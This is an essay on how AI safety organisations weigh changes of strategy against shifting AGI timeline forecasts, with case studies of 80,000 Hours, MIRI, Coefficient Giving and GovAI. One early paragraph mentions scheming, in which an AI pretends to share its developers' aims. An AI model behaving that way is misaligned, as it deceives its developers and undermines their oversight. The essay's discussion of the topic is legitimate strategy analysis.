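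In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and he thinks leaders are unlikely to release an AI while such a problem remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release an AI without noticing them. Solving a legible problem therefore removes the obstacle that was delaying a release, and the illegible problems do their harm sooner. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value or does net harm.

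Wei Dai thinks it is safer to campaign for a pause, work on illegible problems directly, or make them legible. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, covers the same idea. His list of such problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, which he thinks also affects those who choose AI safety strategies.

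The value of solving a legible problem depends on whether companies would really wait for a solution. As an invented example, suppose that solving one reduces the risk by 2 points if the company would have released its model anyway, but raises it by 3 points if the company would have waited. The work is then worth doing if the chance that the company would have waited is below 40%. Critics of Dai's view see little sign that companies would wait for a solution to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims, so they think preventing it is clearly good. Dai isn't certain enough to talk others out of that work.

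Alexander describes a similar conflict. Some supporters of a pause want safety-minded employees to leave AI companies and safety-minded companies to stop on their own. If the race continued anyway, the companies still in it would have fewer people able to make the last stage safer. An organisation that works for a pause can avoid most of this conflict by choosing tactics that would not make the last stage more dangerous if the race continued.

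Short- and long-timeline work seem to conflict less often, since a training programme and a team advising companies can run at the same time. They conflict mainly over things the whole field shares, such as its reputation or access to officials.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is for organisations to have different thresholds for changing strategy. These differences would follow from each organisation's honest estimate of its skills and what it would lose by switching. But organisations with similar estimates would still move together, so they would need another way to separate, such as deciding at random. If twenty identical organisations each pivoted with probability two thirds, about thirteen would move on average, and chance variation in that number would lose the field only about 0.6%.

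Few boards would accept that method. A more practical one is for an organisation to announce a planned pivot a month early and ask what others intend. If ten others announce the same pivot, the organisation has a reason to stay with its current work, because the new line of work is filling up. Their plans are also a reason to raise *p* if they are based on private evidence, but not if the others are reacting to a report the organisation has already read.

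People can also record their judgements before discussing them. In the cascade example, this would make all twenty readings available instead of about four. The method works only if the first judgements stay on record. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, exchanged statements privately, revised them in response to each other and converged on many points. They published only their final statements, so readers can't see how far apart they began. They had converged less in an earlier debate that used the same process, which suggests that the process alone doesn't produce agreement.

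Recording judgements first does little if everyone has already read the same report. To lower the correlation, some organisations would have to use different evidence. One might rely on company data about real work, as Naam does, and another on interviews or the pace of discoveries. Reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 would more than double the effective number of judgements, which no increase in the number of organisations could do.

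The third remedy is to reserve some effort for whichever timeline is out of favour. The table shows what happens if two of the twenty organisations keep doing slow-building work while the other eighteen do work that yields results quickly.

| *p* | Loss with no reserve | Loss with two organisations in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0.4% |

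The reserve helps most if the field's belief later falls back, as in the first row. It also preserves teachers and contacts that would take years to replace. But the assumption of square-root returns favours the reserve, because it makes the first few teams in a line extremely productive. With constant returns, the reserve would lose 3% at *p* = 0.5 and 8% at *p* = 0.95, and with squared returns it would lose 18% at *p* = 0.5.

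A reserve needs a funder that will keep paying for it while the rest of the field is excited about something else, and the large funders are as likely as anyone to get caught up in the excitement. They could decide in advance, while opinion is calm, how large a share the reserve will get and for how long. Leicht doubts that the field can diversify its funding just by deciding to, since many organisations have no alternative to the few existing funders. He expects groups with a clear political identity or a narrow subject, such as security or labour, to find money elsewhere. He also wants staff at AI companies who will soon be rich to say early what they would like to support, so that new organisations can form before the money arrives.

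A reserve and varied thresholds both depend on some organisations keeping their strategy when others change theirs. A training programme that carried on unchanged through November 2026 may have had good reasons, or its managers may just have been slow to react. Either way, having two or three such programmes among twenty is useful to the field, and a funder should hesitate before pressing the last of them to change.

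## Real changes of strategy compared with the models

A few organisations have published their reasons for changing strategy, which we can compare with the models. The career adviser 80,000 Hours shifted its new work towards AGI in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from technical research to policy and communications. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, is the obvious candidate for an example of gradual change.

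Three cases are too few to test the models. Organisations that consider a change and decide against it seldom say so, so the documented cases are probably unusual. None of these organisations published a probability of short timelines or an estimate of its switching cost, so any comparison with the models involves some inference.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In March and April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, it wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, and that most of its staff would not have predicted this five years earlier. It also gave reasons that depend less on the date, namely that few people were working on the risks and that laws and norms for AI were still open to influence.

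The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and kept that ranking, but it shifted more of its work to match. It stopped writing new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI, nearly stopped investigating careers in other areas, and reduced its work on building the effective altruism community. It kept its old articles and podcast episodes online. It went ahead with a new edition of its career guide because the text was nearly ready and it had a book deal.

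80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, in the version on its website, explains why some teams would change more than others. A new article on another subject would take time from an article on AGI. Listing another job outside AI took almost nothing from the search for AI jobs, so the job board kept listing such jobs, with a higher bar. An organisation should make such distinctions if it compares what each activity adds with what it displaces. Finishing the book is like letting a training programme's current students graduate before closing it.

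The change at 80,000 Hours was large for its writers but small for its advisers, who were already giving priority to people interested in AI risk. Growth probably made the change easier, because an organisation that is hiring can shift its mix of work without moving or losing as many people. 80,000 Hours (2025) counted about 37 staff and contractors in 2024, and it had 50 staff by early 2026.

### Whether 80,000 Hours wavered

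Changes in forecasts soon weakened the case for the decision, then strengthened it again. In January, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reported that the average Metaculus forecast date for strong AGI had moved later by two and a half years during 2025. In July, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the January piece "might just be the worst-timed thing" he had ever published. He was giving his own views, not the organisation's.

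| Date | Forecasts | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Metaculus expects strong AGI in July 2031 | Announces its focus on AGI |
| January 2026 | Metaculus expects it in November 2033 | Keeps the focus |
| May 2026 | Several forecasters have moved earlier again | Keeps the focus and advertises eight jobs |
| July and August 2026 | Wiblin's timelines are about a year shorter than in January | Keeps the focus and expands its headhunting team |

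80,000 Hours kept its strategy but changed its stated belief about timelines. Until January 2026, the announcement on its website referred to "AGI by 2030". It then changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. By then, other people's forecasts were starting to move earlier again.

An organisation that followed the forecasts more closely would have changed course repeatedly. Suppose it focused on AGI only while the Metaculus date was less than seven years away. The date was six and a half years away at the start of 2025 and nearly eight years away in January 2026, so the organisation would have adopted that focus and dropped it within about a year.

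One of two possible explanations for why 80,000 Hours kept its strategy is a range of inaction. The organisation wrote that the focus on AGI was "now our default strategic direction", and that it would therefore have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. This is hysteresis in the sense we used earlier, because the threshold depends on the organisation's current strategy.

The other explanation is that 80,000 Hours' belief never came near the break-even point. It was choosing between AI and other world problems, whereas the organisation in our example chooses between AI work that yields results quickly and AI work that builds slowly. AGI in 2033 is almost as good a reason to focus on AI as AGI in 2031. Wiblin argued in January that even ten years would not be a comfortable amount of time to prepare. The current strategy (80,000 Hours, 2026) assumes only that AI able to do most economically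 valuable cognitive tasks will probably exist by 2040, a conservative date chosen so that the document would not go out of date quickly.

We can't tell which explanation is right from the organisation's conduct, because both predict no change of strategy. The second seems more likely to us. If 2040 is soon enough to justify the strategy, a delay of two and a half years would be no reason to abandon it, even if the organisation lost nothing by switching. A shift in forecasts to 2060 would be a much better test.

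A different rule could have changed the date of the original decision. An organisation with no switching costs might have concentrated on AI years earlier, since it already ranked the problem first. One that waited in early 2025 for another six months of evidence would have seen forecasts lengthen and might have delayed the decision until 2026. It would then have missed the public interest in the scenario *AI 2027*, about which 80,000 Hours made a video with more than five million views.

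After METR's report in November 2026, the organisation urged its readers to change jobs sooner. This advice was more urgent than before, but consistent with the strategy the organisation had adopted in 2025.

### The request for a condition of return

In 2025, 80,000 Hours said it was planning to identify signs that its new strategy was going wrong, and that it would revisit its priorities after that year. It didn't name a result that would make it return to its old strategy.

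One forum reader asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to specific conditions for returning to a broader focus, such as AI investment falling below a stated amount per year or models failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader wanted to reassure people who work on other causes that the change was reversible.

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that its strategy would change if it no longer thought making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem. Outsiders can't check whether this condition has been met. The reader's version would have been easier to check, much like the written limits we recommended for a range of inaction.

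The proposed conditions also have weaknesses. Models might pass the chosen benchmark even if AGI were still far away, in which case the organisation would never meet its condition for return. A test scheduled for 2030 would leave the organisation without a check for five years. A better commitment might combine a yearly review with a few measures chosen in advance, and require the organisation to publish its reasons if it stayed.

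### The complaint about lost audiences

Another forum reader, called Rocky in the replies, supported the new work but regretted the loss of the old organisation. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to start the AGI work under a separate name and keep at least a small version of its service for people interested in many causes. Over thirteen years that service had been refined and had gained trust and visibility in search engines, and Rocky thought newer projects could not replace it quickly. Rocky also argued that even if transformative AI was five years away, the world would still need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work.

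In models of strategy, this is a switching cost that falls partly on other people. If 80,000 Hours counted only its own losses, it would underestimate the total.

A member of staff replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one, but was mainly asking how to use the staff, website and contacts it already had. The staff member conceded that the organisation might reach its traditional audience less well, and that this "might even reduce our impact on AI", but said that staying broad would mean missing new audiences and misrepresenting how urgent it thought the problem was. The organisation published its strategy partly to help others fill the gap, and the announcement mentioned two other career services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

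Later figures don't settle the dispute. By September 2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' content that year as in all of 2024, mainly because of video. But 80,000 Hours warned that its YouTube audience might be less engaged than its other audiences. Visits to its website fell in the second half of 2025, which its *Half-year update* attributed to reduced marketing. It had cut that marketing after an analysis found that paid advertisements cost more per promising user than it had hoped, so timelines don't explain the fall.

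None of these figures measures the loss Rocky described. Someone who wanted advice on a career in global health and went elsewhere, or gave up, would not show up in the total hours of video watched. To measure that loss, 80,000 Hours would need to know what such people did instead.

### MIRI leaves technical research behind

MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people, had changed its main work before. According to MIRI, it spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it turned to Agent Foundations, theoretical research on how ideal reasoners and decision-makers should work. From 2017 to 2020 it focused on research projects that needed much more engineering, and it then spent several years exploring other options.

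In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main work, and it explained the change in a strategy post in early 2024. One main reason was that it thought the field of AI alignment was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The other was that it thought ChatGPT had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss that danger, so governments might now act. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

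MIRI continued a little alignment research and set up a team to study the technical side of AI governance. The largest documented loss was the Agent Foundations team, which left at the end of June 2024. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding, but decided that parting ways made the most sense (MIRI, 2024).

Hosting the team would have preserved some capacity to return to the work. MIRI rejected that option, which suggests to us that it didn't expect to return. It published no condition for going back, and said only that technical research would not be its top priority "at least for the foreseeable future".

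The change was slow and hard on the staff. Abram Demski, a member of the team, was still out of a job in August (abramdemski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). The discussions that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and later he had to apply for grants and jobs. In our example the switching cost begins when the organisation switches, but Demski's account shows that an organisation can lose output for months while it is still deciding.

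MIRI also looked quieter to outsiders in 2024, and a member of its communications team wrote that making the shift was a large part of the reason. The organisation had to build a communications team almost from scratch, and its charity status limited its work in Washington. At the end of 2024, it had enough reserves for about two years (MIRI, 2024). The new work has since produced visible results, including a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is much harder to judge whether the work has made an international agreement more likely.

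Readers of the strategy post raised two objections that the models also give reason for. One reader asked whether people hired for technical skills could do policy work, which is the problem of poor fit. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage other people from doing technical research. If that happened, the switch would reduce the field's slow-building work by more than MIRI's own share.

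The research team left more than a year after the 2023 change of focus. An organisation that changed course because of the November 2026 evidence would still be early in that process, so it will be some time before anyone can study such a case as closely as this one.

### Timelines and pessimism about research

MIRI's decision reflected how long it expected alignment research to take, as well as how long it thought the world had. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment "in time", which depends on both estimates. The June newsletter also combined them, saying that rapid AI progress had made Soares and Yudkowsky more pessimistic about Agent Foundations producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

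Timelines clearly played a part, but the two men also had a reason that would apply on long timelines. According to a footnote in the strategy post, quoted by a commenter, both believe humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would prefer people to become more intelligent first. Yudkowsky's pessimism was also older than the political opportunity, since he had published a very pessimistic post in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

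We can separate the three influences with the invented example, treating policy as the quick-payoff work and alignment research as the slow-building work.

- If only timelines changed, *p* would rise and the payoffs would stay the same. The break-even belief would still be 1/3, and longer timelines could bring the organisation back to research.
- If only its view of research changed, the value of research in the long world might fall from 8 to 3. Policy work is worth 4 in that world and 10 in the short one, so it would be better at every value of *p*. No news about timelines could then bring the organisation back.
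- If only its view of policy changed, the break-even belief could move a long way. Suppose policy work had been worth 3 in the short world and 1 in the long one before ChatGPT. The organisation would then have preferred policy only if *p* was above 0.88. When the values rose to 10 and 4, the break-even belief fell to 1/3. An organisation at *p* = 0.5 would have had a good reason to change without any news about timelines.

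MIRI's statements support all three influences but don't show how much each contributed. We think the second and third probably mattered more than the first. MIRI wanted a halt lasting "a very long time", which makes little sense for someone who thinks alignment needs only a few more years of research.

MIRI did technical research for about ten years, including several in which AI improved quickly, and then changed its main work. This looks like a pivot after a long stay in the range of inaction, but it fits the model only loosely. MIRI had already ended its previous main programme by 2020 and was looking for a new one, so it may have had less to lose by switching in 2023 than in 2018. Its choice then was closer to that of a new organisation with several possible projects, which can sensibly wait.

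If MIRI had followed a rule based only on timelines, it could have entered policy before ChatGPT, when it saw little chance that governments would listen. If we are right about the third influence, that would have been too early. An organisation should therefore review its payoffs as well as its *p*, and record which of them led it to change strategy.

### Gradual shifts at a funder and an adviser

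A large funder should be the best example of reweighting. As we saw earlier, Coefficient Giving expected its AI safety grants to more than double between 2025 and 2026. This would have been a very large shift towards AI if its budget had stayed the same, but its other spending has also grown. In August 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell announced in the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion.

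These figures can't show how the shares changed, because they cover different periods and leave out the funder's other programmes. They also don't show whether timelines caused the growth. Under the square-root returns we used earlier, the best division of a budget doesn't depend on its size, so a funder that became richer should spend more on everything. A large increase in AI safety spending could therefore come from greater wealth or from expecting AI sooner.

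80,000 Hours provides a better-documented example of reweighting, from before its 2025 announcement. From 2018 it ran a headhunting service that gave employers lists of promising candidates. It paused the service in January 2021 because early data suggested that career advice was more cost-effective, and because it was running too many programmes for its size. It restarted the service in 2023.

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for the restart. It knew more people it could recommend, there were more jobs to fill, and its staff now thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. Only the last reason concerns timelines, and the other two might have been enough without it. The organisation added a small programme and kept its others, so this was a gradual shift, two years before the more visible jump.

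The service ran 491 searches between 2023 and the middle of 2025. The organisation knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. It has kept the service and continued to adjust it. In 2025 it developed an automated search that cut the human time needed from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. Later that year it moved staff back towards AI-assisted searches carried out by people, because it thought a few excellent searches for the best employers were worth more than many good ones.

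The pause and restart are the only complete reversal in these cases. They are consistent with a low switching cost, since a small team can stop and start again without closing the rest of the organisation. They don't fit a rule based only on timelines, because cost-effectiveness led to the pause and several changes led to the restart.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes another possible response. GovAI, an AI governance research group, began ten years ago from the speculative premise that AI would transform the world in the coming decades. It now treats that premise as settled and asks how decision-makers can shape the change. It expects demand for its work to grow and plans to extend it. GovAI seems to have changed its beliefs far more than the kind of work it does, perhaps because governance research and training are useful on many timelines.

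Even an organisation that expects AI soon depends on slow work that somebody did earlier. Headhunting seems to produce results quickly, since it finds people who can start a job now, but it relies on a database of candidates that takes years to build. When 80,000 Hours (2026) advertised in August for someone to run its database, it called the database the team's biggest constraint. About half of the people whom employers eventually hired for the roles it searched had never been in the database.
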